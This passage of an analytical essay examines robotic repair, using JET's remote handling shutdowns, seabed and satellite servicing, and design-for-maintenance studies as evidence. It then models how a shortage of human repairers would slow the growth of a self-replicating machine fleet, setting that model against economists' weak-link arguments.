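4. Tighten all four to a set torque and withdraw the tool.

When nothing went wrong, the two most experienced operators typically took about 2 minutes 44 seconds per tile, and the least experienced took 4 minutes. Of the 50 tiles, 41 needed no extra steps. Problems with the other nine took up 30% of the total working time, and two of those nine accounted for 64% of that lost time.

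The longest delay lasted 28 minutes. The tile wouldn't go into its final position, and then a dowel jammed. The operator took the tile off to look for the cause, found nothing wrong, and succeeded on the next try. The two longest delays needed only a small adjustment, and the operator spent most of the time finding that out. So even with guide pins and a fixed procedure, the occasional hard case was partly a problem of diagnosis. A trainee was at the controls for the four longest delays, though, so practice would probably have shortened them.

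These timings cover only fitting new tiles. Boessenkool and colleagues expect removal to be less predictable, because old parts may be stuck, bent, discoloured by heat or covered in dust. They also note that the tile carriers had to fit around components already in the vessel, so the design was a compromise. A completely new design could have been easier for the robot.

### JET's first fully remote shutdown

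JET's designers planned for remote maintenance from the start, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the first shutdown done entirely that way came in 1998. A person inside the vessel would have received a year's permitted dose of radiation within an hour. *Experiences from the First Ever Remote Handling Operations at JET* (Rolfe, 1999) describes how operators removed 144 modules from the divertor, the part of the vessel that draws impurities out of the hot gas, and installed 192 modules of a new design.

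The divertor had many of the features described above. Slots for dowels aligned each module, and the support structure had prewired sockets. The captive bolts could float slightly inside the module, which reduced the risk that sideways loads would make them seize. If a bolt was damaged, the robot could replace both it and its nut.

All 480 old bolts came undone, typically at a torque within 20% of that used to tighten them. Some modules had partly bonded to the metal underneath, and the operator had to twist them while lifting.

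Rolfe also compares remote work with earlier work by hand:

| Task | Remote | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Install divertor modules | 0.55 per hour | 0.38 per hour (older design) |
| Replace small electrical sockets | 4 per hour | 8 per hour (estimate) |
| Fit inner wall tiles | 2.1 per hour | 5 per hour |
| Inspect the whole vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours |

The robot did best on the divertor modules. We would expect this if design for remote handling helps, but the two rates are for different modules. The manual rates for modules and tiles are also for a single team, though two teams usually worked at once.

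Four people worked each remote shift, so installing one module took about seven person-hours, not counting rehearsals or the engineers on call. Remote handling kept people out of the radiation, but these figures don't show that it saved labour.

Over 15 weeks, the teams handled more than 450 components and completed 38 planned tasks. They also completed ten tasks that nobody had identified before work in the vessel began. Equipment problems caused less than three days of delay in total.

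The most awkward surprise involved a waveguide, a metal tube that carries microwaves. A distorted bracket had put it under strain, and its bolt didn't turn even when the team applied close to the torque expected to damage it. The team spent three days preparing levers, an inspection scope and electric shears, then levered the tube sideways until the bolt came free. Sheet-metal parts that people had custom-made in earlier shutdowns also kept two of the new modules from fitting as planned. The team removed the modules and cut away the excess by hand.

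Rolfe credits the success of the unplanned tasks to having a person in control, who could try out ideas almost as if standing inside the vessel. This may matter less often elsewhere than at JET, since engineers keep modifying an experimental machine, and a factory full of identical robots should hold fewer surprises. But aging may cause more problems elsewhere, because JET's old modules had been installed only about two years earlier and had far less time to deteriorate than a 30-year-old pump.

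### Human control at JET and ITER

Nearly two decades later, people still controlled the work closely. Owen and Skilton (2017) report in *Remote Handling at JET* that at least four operators, and usually six, worked in the control room. The booms could make some movements automatically, but a person checked the path first, and fully autonomous operation wasn't possible.

JET has since finished its experiments, and operators will eventually remove more than 4,000 tiles and components from the vessel. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* reports that upgrading the remote handling system took more than 400,000 hours. That is up to 100 hours of preparation for each component, although the upgraded system will presumably have other uses. Nuclear Engineering International's *Remote handling upgrade to aid JET decommissioning* reports that the overhaul included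 MASCOT, which still relies on an operator's sense of touch.

ITER, a much larger fusion machine under construction in France, will also depend on remote maintenance. Boessenkool and colleagues expect people to stay in control there because of the radiation, the toxic materials, and the complex, unpredictable tasks. JET's engineers designed their newer planning software, which guides operators through each procedure, to work for ITER as well. Because these are still plans, we don't yet know how well the exchanges will go.

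### Equipment on the seabed

Oil and gas companies install wellheads and valves on the seabed, often deeper than divers can safely work. Pilots on a ship service them with remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), underwater robots on a cable. The equipment has connectors that plug together underwater and standard sockets for the ROV's tools. The control electronics often sit in a separate unit that a ship can lift to the surface and replace.

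This equipment also addresses one of Binder's three doubts about robots, that they may not be able to push hard without anything to brace against. An ROV floating beside a stiff valve would push itself away, so designers fit the equipment with a handle for the ROV to hold or a socket for it to dock with before it turns the valve.

Undersea servicing is an established business, which is good evidence that suitable hardware works outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that software could do the job alone, because pilots usually steer the arms.

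### The Draper study of 1981

Engineers were planning robotic repair in space more than 40 years ago. In *Phase 1 Study to Define an Approach for Developing a Computer-Based System*, written for NASA, Nevins, De Fazio and colleagues (1981) at the Draper Laboratory divided the work into five classes: replacement, assembly and disassembly, diagnosis, verification, and refurbishment. They left refurbishment for the future.

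They found that a robot needs much less precision to replace a large module designed for exchange than to replace a single component on a circuit board. The module could be out of position by about an inch, while the component had to be within about a thousandth of an inch of its correct position.

Nevins and colleagues thought verification was "perhaps the most difficult task". It requires confirming, before and after installation, that the mechanical, electrical and thermal connections meet the specification, and recording exactly what was done. Diagnosis looked simpler only because they assumed that every major module would monitor its own parts and report any fault, which leaves the module's designer to work out how to diagnose faults.

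The study was a paper analysis and did not test a repair robot. Its account of robot abilities is long out of date, but its list of obstacles on existing satellites is less dated. The list includes blocked access, welded pipes and fasteners not designed to be undone.

### Satellites with and without provision for servicing

In 1981, NASA's Multimission Modular Spacecraft was the only type of spacecraft designed for repair in orbit. Its modules for attitude control (which keeps the craft pointing the right way), data handling and power had a common interface so they could be swapped easily. Its scientific instruments, propulsion unit, solar panels and antennas lacked this interface.

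The first satellite of this type, Solar Max, lost the ability to point precisely, and shuttle astronauts replaced its attitude control module in 1984. They also replaced an instrument's electronics box that wasn't designed to be replaced in orbit. The mission showed that modules help with repair and that people can improvise well without them.

In 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA tested a pair of satellites called Orbital Express. One used a robot arm to move a battery to the other and pumped fuel to it, in some trials with little human control. This is better evidence of autonomy than anything at JET. But both satellites were new and built to work together, so the test involved no worn parts or unexpected modifications.

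Most satellites have no such provision, but some companies have found ways to service them anyway. Northrop Grumman launched two spacecraft, in 2019 and 2020, that attached to ageing communications satellites by the nozzle of the main engine and took over their steering. Many large communications satellites have a similar nozzle, so spacecraft can attach to them in the same way, even though the nozzle wasn't designed for this.

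The company's Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on 21 July 2026, according to NASA (2026). ABC News' *Private mission launches to extend life of out-of-gas communication satellites* (2026) reports that the vehicle will use two arms to attach "jetpacks", each the size of a washing machine, to three satellites that are running low on fuel. The journey to their orbit takes about a year, so the robot hasn't attached any yet. Even if all three attachments succeed, they will add an engine to each satellite without repairing anything inside it.

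Another mission in 2026 failed. NASA paid Katalyst Space $30 million to raise the orbit of Swift, a space telescope that was sinking towards the atmosphere and had no fixtures for a robot to grip. Katalyst's three-armed spacecraft, LINK, launched on 3 July. On 19 August, NASA announced that LINK would not capture or boost Swift because of a problem with its attitude control (Low, 2026, *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*). LINK did get close to the telescope, according to a September report (Dinner, 2026, *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*).

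In *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*, Smith (2026) quotes Katalyst's Kieran Wilson, who largely blamed the loss of LINK's reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft. Power switches had also failed, and an unresponsive thruster valve had set the craft spinning. The robot arms unfolded as expected, but because of the other failures, LINK never tested whether a robot could grip a satellite without fixtures.

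It better illustrates a different problem, that repair robots break down too. JET's engineers require that no failure can leave a robot stranded in the vessel. When a broken wire left a camera arm stuck there in 1998, the operators used MASCOT to push it back to where they could withdraw it. LINK had no second robot to help it.

### Binder's argument for designing repair away

Binder argues that replacing a module splits a repair in a cramped space into two easier jobs. A robot swaps the module on site. The failed module then goes to a bench, where robots could work on it much as they do in production. Aviation and data centres already use this approach.

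An economy that built all its equipment from scratch could go further. Designers could put cable runs where machines can reach them, position modules with dowel pins and use connectors that machines can join. The remaining repairs would mostly be done by touch in confined places on older equipment. Binder expects that people would keep doing some of this work and that owners would scrap some of the equipment instead. Binder guesses that only a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's robots if an AI could do any remote job.

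Under that assumption, the lack of autonomy at JET matters less. An AI that could do everything MASCOT's operators do would already have suitable hardware. A person can take two years to become an expert operator, but developers could copy a trained AI to as many robots as they liked. It is harder to say how much repair would be left after a redesign.

### Faults between modules

Module replacement works best when the fault is inside a module. In 1998, JET's support engineers had spare units for the remote handling equipment and were trained to trace faults to the right one. But the only two failures that seriously interrupted the work were breaks in the boom's wiring, which had about 1,000 wires and 15,000 connections. Nevins and colleagues also counted changes to wiring and pipework among the more demanding jobs. A designer could make a whole wiring harness replaceable, but a robot would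 then have to route it, and Binder doubts that robots can do that.

Connection faults also lead to wasted swaps. Pulling out a module and plugging in another can clear a poor contact, just as reseating a transceiver can. The machine then works, but the removed module tests as good, a result maintenance engineers call "no fault found".

Suppose a robot swaps 100 modules, but 30 of them are good and the real fault in those machines is a bad connection. The workshop has to test all 100 modules to find the 70 faulty ones, and the owner needs enough spares to cover all 100 in the meantime. If the bad connection returns in half of the 30 machines, the robot has to make 15 more visits. Self-testing would catch some of these cases, but a module can work perfectly while the socket behind it is corroded.

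### The failed module still needs work

The hypothetical pump in the introduction takes a mechanic 8 hours to repair. Suppose a robot could swap the pump's cartridge in an hour without help, but a person had to spend 5 hours rebuilding the old one. Human repair hours per failure would fall from 8 to 5, even though no mechanic would visit the pump.

A workshop is a much better place for a robot because it has good lighting, fixed arms and special tools. It could also receive about 2,200 cartridges a year from 1,000 such pumps, enough to make programming and training worthwhile. Moving a worn part to a bench solves the access problem but doesn't remove corrosion, and the air-conditioner robot could not handle seized screws or bent covers even at its fixed workstation.

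JET's operators had a similar experience when they discovered that one of the new divertor modules was wired incorrectly. The robot removed it and the two modules next to it, but a person had to correct the wiring outside the vessel before the robot put all three back.

Scrapping failed modules avoids the bench work, but the economy then has to make more replacements, which takes capacity away from growth.

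### Paying for access

Designing for robots also has drawbacks. Nevins and colleagues warned that the interfaces for exchangeable modules added weight and constrained the rest of the spacecraft. JET needs a special tool for each type of tile or component. On a factory floor, a cartridge a metre long needs about a metre of clear space in front of it, which the owner could otherwise use for another machine.

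These costs are easiest to justify for parts that fail often. Suppose the cartridge design adds $1,000 to the price of the pump and saves 3 hours of a mechanic's time per failure, at $50 an hour. With 2.2 failures a year, the design saves $330 a year and pays for itself in about three years, ignoring the cost of the robot and the value of shorter stoppages. For a part that failed once in 20 years, the same change would save $7.50 a year and take 133 years to pay for itself.

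Designers would therefore tend not to redesign equipment for the rare failures, which are also the ones robots have the least training data for. Designers also have to guess which parts will fail, because a new design has no repair history. But a shortage of mechanics would encourage designs that need fewer of them. If mechanics became so scarce that an hour of their time was worth $500, the redesign for the rare failure would pay off in about 13 years.

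### Equipment already in place

Redesign does little for existing machines. In Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, the maintenance professor Diego Galar writes that robots now commonly inspect industrial plants but rarely intervene in them, because the plants were designed for people to maintain. An unclear label or undocumented change that a technician could work around may stop a robot from continuing. Even the maintainability standard published in 2025 doesn't mention who or what will do the maintenance.

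Galar blames the equipment for this rather than the robots' dexterity. That goes too far, because the laboratory robots often failed to remove parts from desktop computers. But clear markings, standard interfaces and accurate records would probably help.

Rapid growth would make old equipment less important. If the stock of machines doubled every year and all the new ones were designed for robots to repair, the original machines would make up half of the stock after one year and about 3% after five. Binder's argument is therefore much stronger for the later years of such an expansion than for its start, when the robots would still depend on mines, steelworks and chip factories designed for people to repair.

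## Growth models with a shortage of human repairers

Published estimates of how fast robots could multiply mostly assume that machines already do every job, so they leave out broken machines that only a person can fix.

### Estimates that assume full automation

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought, used two rough calculations to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. In the first, they compared the physical capital of US manufacturers with their yearly output. In 2022 manufacturers had about $2.10 of capital for each dollar of output, so they would need about two years to produce new capital worth as much as their existing capital. Davidson and Hadshar thought that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

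They also estimated how soon a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 of work a year could pay for a copy of itself. Dividing the robot's price by the value of its yearly work gives five months. They raised this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the human office work included in a robot's price. Elsewhere in the same note they put the doubling time at "a few years", so the estimate isn't precise.

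Neither calculation has a separate term for breakdowns. If a tenth of the factories' capital wore out each year, replacing it would use about a fifth of their output, and the two years in the first calculation would become 2.6 years.

Binder's estimate is more detailed. If the economy reinvested everything it produced, it would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year with factories running at the pace they could sustain in an emergency, doubling every 14 months. If the factories never stopped, it would grow at a rate of 0.95 a year, doubling every 9 months. People would consume some of the output, which would slow growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months.

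Binder subtracts wear using official US depreciation rates, typically 10% to 20% a year for equipment and 2% to 4% for buildings. These rates stay the same however many hours a machine runs. If wear rose in line with output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at the emergency pace and 9 points lower at the nonstop pace. The doubling time would rise from 9 months to about 10 months.

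However, the official rates come from the ages at which owners retired equipment that people had been repairing all along. A machine that lasted 15 years with a mechanic might have lasted two without one. The rates therefore measure the wear that remains after repair, and using them assumes that the repairs continue.

In Binder's model, robots do those repairs and all other physical labour. Each robot costs $30,000, replaces about four workers and is controlled by AI in data centres. Even if the robots and the computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a little over two years with factories running their present hours. So if robots could do repairs only at great expense, growth would slow but not stop. Neither estimate includes repairs that robots can't do at all.

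### Machines with finite lives

An earlier treatment of replicating machines with finite lives is in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. The basic effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a machine makes one copy of itself per cycle and dies after a fixed number of cycles:

| Copies made before the machine dies | Growth of the population per cycle |
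|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

A machine that makes one copy and then wears out only replaces itself. But if machines last long enough to make five copies, their population grows almost as fast as if they never wore out, because the early copies have the most time to multiply. Wearing out slows growth severely only when machines last little longer than the time they need to make one copy.

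A machine that people can repair doesn't have a fixed lifespan. A shortage of repairers would shorten the average lifespan, and the effect on growth would depend on how short it became.

### A model with a fixed number of repairers

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. It describes a fleet of N identical machines that build copies of themselves and sometimes break.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
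|---|---|---|
| b | New machines built per machine-year | 0.9 |
| d | Machines retired per machine-year, even with full repair | 0.1 |
| f | Repairs needed per machine-year | 4 |
| u | Share of repairs that need a person | 0.1 |
| h | Hours of human work for each of those repairs | 5 |
| H | Hours that all the repairers supply in a year | 1.6 billion |

The last figure represents a million repairers working 1,600 hours each. The human repair hours per machine-year are f × u × h, or 2 hours in this example. Dividing the supply of hours by this figure gives the number of machines that people can keep in full repair:

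N* = H ÷ (f × u × h) = 800 million

Until the fleet reaches that size, it grows at a rate of b − d = 0.8 a year and doubles every 0.87 years. A fleet of one million machines would take a little over eight years to reach 800 million.

At that point every repairer is busy, but growth doesn't stop. The repairers continue to fix as many faults as 800 million machines produce, and owners scrap the other machines that break and need a person:

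machines added per year = (b − d) × N − f × u × (N − N*)

As the fleet gets much larger than N*, the repairers save a smaller and smaller fraction of it. The growth rate falls towards b − d − fu, which is 0.4 a year, and the doubling time rises gradually towards 1.73 years:

| Growth of the fleet | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 400 million to 800 million | 0.87 |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 1.01 |
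| 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion | 1.28 |
| 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion | 1.47 |
| 6.4 billion to 12.8 billion | 1.59 |

Growing from 800 million to 12.8 billion takes 5.3 years instead of 3.5, so the shortage of repairers costs the fleet nearly two years.

The number of human repairers therefore limits how many machines can be kept in full repair, but not how many can exist. In this example, a machine that never gets a human repair still lasts two years on average and builds 1.8 others in that time. The fleet can keep growing without human repairers as long as the average machine builds more than one other before it fails permanently.

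If 30% of repairs needed a person instead of 10%, the machines would fail this test, because without repairers they would last about nine months and build only 0.7 of a replacement each. The number of machines that people could keep in full repair would fall to 267 million, and the fleet would level off at three times that number, or 800 million.

The dividing line is fu = b − d. On this line, the fleet adds the same number of machines each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Above it, the fleet eventually stops growing. To stay below this line with these values of b and d, machines must average more than 15 months between faults that only a person can fix. The hypothetical pump from the introduction fails about 2.2 times a year, so a fleet with that failure rate could keep growing only if robots could fix at least 64% of the failures.

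Owners could store the broken machines instead of scrapping them. The working fleet would grow no faster, because the repairers would never repair the whole backlog. Storage would pay off only if robots could later do the repairs.

### How realistic is scrapping?

Scrapping a machine that needs a five-hour repair would be less wasteful in a fast-growing economy than it is today. In Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy. One reason is that early output is worth much more than late output when owners can reinvest it at a high return. If capital grows at 0.8 a year, a machine that works for two years is worth about 80% as much as one that works for ten.

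The timing of failures also affects how fast the fleet grows. The model assumes a fault is equally likely at any age, although f may start low because a fast-growing fleet is young. If every machine ran for exactly two years and then failed permanently, the fleet would double every 1.05 years. With random faults and the same average life, doubling takes 1.73 years, because some machines fail before building anything.

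On the other hand, the model treats all machines as interchangeable. If a valve stuck in a steelworks, the owner would want to replace only the failed module rather than scrap the plant. If a robot couldn't reach that module, the whole plant might have to wait for a person. One such fault could idle hundreds of working machines, so the model probably understates the cost of a shortage of repairers in large connected plants.

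### Fewer hours or fewer human repairs

If engineers cut the human repair hours per machine-year by a factor of ten, the existing repairers could look after 8 billion machines instead of 800 million. But the fleet would grow tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings, in only 2.9 years. To keep every machine in full repair indefinitely with the same number of people, engineers would have to halve the hours per machine-year each time the fleet doubled, a cut of 55% a year.

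How the hours are cut makes a large difference to later growth. If better tools let people work ten times as fast, h falls from 5 hours to half an hour. But the same number of faults still need a person, so growth still slows towards 0.4 a year once the repairers are fully occupied.

If robots instead learn to do nine-tenths of the repairs that people now do, u falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The growth rate then never drops below 0.76 a year, and the doubling time never exceeds 0.91 years. Machines that break a tenth as often would have the same benefit. Either change postpones the shortage and makes it much less harmful, whereas faster human repair only postpones it.

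### Workers from other jobs

Binder expects robots to leave people only a few percent of tasks, which workers from automated jobs would do. If people had to do one task in 20, Binder thinks 20-fold growth would be possible before labour ran short. That is about 4.3 doublings, or 3.7 years at the model's initial rate. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

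In the model, redeploying people to repair work increases H. If 100 million people did repairs instead of one million, they could keep 80 billion machines running, about ten for every person alive. The fleet would take another 5.8 years to reach that size. Even if the new repairers took twice as long over each repair as experienced mechanics, the fleet would reach its limit only one doubling earlier.

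But the argument also depends on which tasks are left to people, because "a few percent of tasks" could still include a lot of repair. Hands-on installation, maintenance and repair make up only about 6% of labour by Binder's count. If people kept 3% of all tasks, all from that group, they would still be doing half of it. If half of all repairs needed a person, a million repairers could sustain only 267 million machines. The true share of repairs needing a person would probably be lower, because some of the tasks left to people would be in production, such as routing cables.

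Davidson and Hadshar also expect a period in which AI directs human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them. Forethought estimates that this could double each worker's output, better management could triple the output of firms, and an influx of office workers could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase physical output twelvefold, which rounds down to tenfold.

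If the whole gain applied to repair, it would equal 3.3 doublings. But the threefold gain from management comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms may have better equipment. If only the gains from better workers and more workers applied, the increase would be fourfold, or two doublings. That would postpone the shortage by 1.7 years but wouldn't change the share of faults that need a person.

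We also don't know how well AI could direct people repairing worn machines. AI helped novices repair robots in the trial by Ham and colleagues, but the faults were things like loose cables and wrong settings. A novice who can follow instructions to plug in a cable may still break a seized bolt while trying to loosen it.

### Training enough repairers in time

New repairers also need training. If the number of repairers has to grow as fast as the fleet, the trainees needed at any moment are:

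trainees per working repairer = e^(growth rate × years of training) − 1

At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, three months of training requires about one trainee for every five working repairers, and a year of training requires 1.2 trainees per repairer. An operator needs about two years to become an expert with JET's MASCOT robot, and training that long requires four trainees per repairer. A four-year apprenticeship requires nearly 24, far too many for the experienced people to teach.

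So redeployment works if AI can make people useful within months, but not if repair takes years of practice. Planning ahead would help, because the fleet in the example takes more than eight years to grow from one million machines to 800 million, which is long enough to train people before the shortage begins. Owners would have to pay for that training before there was any shortage.

Spare workers might also be hard to find at first. Binder suggests an investment boom could draw more people into factories before robots replaced them. But there would also be fewer robots to repair at that stage. In Binder's simulations, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. With 50 million robots, a million repairers could spend 32 hours a year on each one, provided they had no other machines to look after.

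A serious shortage would also raise repairers' pay. If a new machine costs $30,000 and a five-hour repair would save an old one, the owner could pay up to $6,000 an hour before replacement became cheaper. Displaced workers would be nearly free, as Binder describes them, only while there were more willing workers than repairs. High pay would attract people from other jobs and give engineers a strong reason to automate the remaining repairs. As machines got cheaper, owners would pay less for repairs and scrap more machines.

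### Repairing the repair robots

Repair robots also break down, but a fleet usually needs few of them. In the example, robots do 3.6 repairs per machine each year. If each repair takes a robot 5 hours, a machine needs 18 hours of robot time a year. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year can therefore handle repairs for about 333 machines, including other repair robots, so only 0.3% of the fleet has to do repairs instead of building machines.

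Repair robots might be less reliable than other machines because they do rougher and more varied work. If they broke down ten times as often, they would add less than 3% to the repairs the fleet needs, and the shortage of human repairers would arrive about 12 days sooner.

Poor reliability across the whole fleet would be far more serious. If each machine had 40 faults a year instead of 4, about 3% of the fleet could still handle the robots' share of the repairs. But four of those faults would need a person, five times the most that would still allow growth. A million repairers could maintain only about 100 million machines.

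We don't know how often general-purpose robots would break down in constant use. Thomas Brown told R&D World that there is a large gap in reliability between a demonstration and real, continuous operation, and that selling a robot involves providing the systems to service and maintain it. This suggests that early robots could need many repairs even when new.

### Economists who stress weak links

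Some economists think scarce human labour would restrain growth much more than Binder expects. Their argument is about essential tasks in general, and repair is one possible example.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy in which more of one task can't fully make up for too little of another. In a simple case with two equally important tasks, A and B:

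output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If machines raise task A to 100 units while people still produce one unit of task B, output is only 1.98. No amount of task A would raise output above 2, so these economists call task B a weak link.

Aghion and colleagues conclude that if machines do only some of the tasks in such an economy, scarce labour prevents explosive growth. Growth can continue steadily if engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In one of their simulations, people do an ever-smaller share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of national income.

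*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines an economy in which 5% of tasks are never automated. One of its examples of a task that people might keep for decades is rewiring a renovated building, which is close to repair. However productive machines become at the tasks they can do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the tasks left to them. The paper assumes that this rate is 0.5% a year.

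Their 5% is the same share as Binder's one task in 20, so we can compare the arguments directly. Jones and Tonetti measure how easily one task makes up for another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and they use a value of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at the other 95% of tasks, their formula gives:

gain in output = 20^(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = about 3.6-fold

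This is the gain if the amount of human work in the remaining tasks stays the same. Suppose instead that people started out doing all the tasks, equally well, and then all moved into the remaining 5%. Each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and the total gain would be about 72-fold. With an elasticity of zero, it would be exactly 20-fold, as Binder says.

The weak-link arithmetic is therefore compatible with Binder's argument, since a 72-fold gain is about six doublings, which would be an industrial explosion by any ordinary standard. The disagreement is more about how soon machines can do 95% of tasks, and whether the remaining 5% will still need people by then.

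Jones and Tonetti expect automation to take a long time. If it continues at its historical pace across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

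*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that AI will be more general-purpose and automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Neither forecast tests whether robots can repair worn machines.

### Is repair a weak link?

A weak link is a task that the economy can't do without. Repair often isn't one, because an owner can buy a new machine instead. That is why the fleet in the first example keeps growing after it runs out of repairers. Repair becomes a weak link when machines break too often to build their own replacements, or when the broken part is in something too valuable to scrap.

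Human work on each new machine would be a much firmer limit. Suppose robots could do every repair, but each new machine needed one hour of human work to install. A million people working 1,600 hours a year could install 1.6 billion machines annually. If a tenth of the fleet retired each year, the fleet could never exceed 16 billion machines, however productive the machines became. Owners couldn't avoid this limit by scrapping machines, because every replacement would need installing too.

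Binder puts installation in the same difficult group as maintenance and repair. If people still had to connect pipes and cables for each new machine, their labor would limit growth even if robots could do every repair. But installers work with new parts, which designers can make easier for robots to connect.

### How long people would keep the remaining repairs

The long-run result depends on whether robots eventually learn the remaining repairs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. The economy then automates every task that growth depends on, and people do only some of the other tasks. This would rule out a permanent shortage of repairers, but mostly because the model assumes that machines can do repairs.

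*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes that assumption for physical tasks. In Bara's example, automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of cognitive work. With computing capacity growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

Those dates depend heavily on the inputs. If computing capacity doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. That such tasks exist is an assumption, and it is hard to see why it would apply to work that human bodies already do. Even with such tasks, output in the model keeps growing, because extra machine work can always partly make up for scarce human work. If physical and cognitive work matter equally and the amount of human work stays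 fixed, output grows half as fast as computing capacity.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which data from one task can help automate others. If such links connect all tasks, the economy eventually reaches full automation, even if some tasks start with very little data. Before that, machines may rapidly take over a few sectors while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Rare repairs produce little data, so they could easily be among the last tasks to be automated.

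The repair model can also include a delay of that kind. Suppose robots learn the remaining repairs five years after the fleet outgrows its human repairers. The fleet ends up about 1.7 years behind one that never had a shortage if 10% of repairs need a person in the meantime, and about 3.7 years behind if 30% do.
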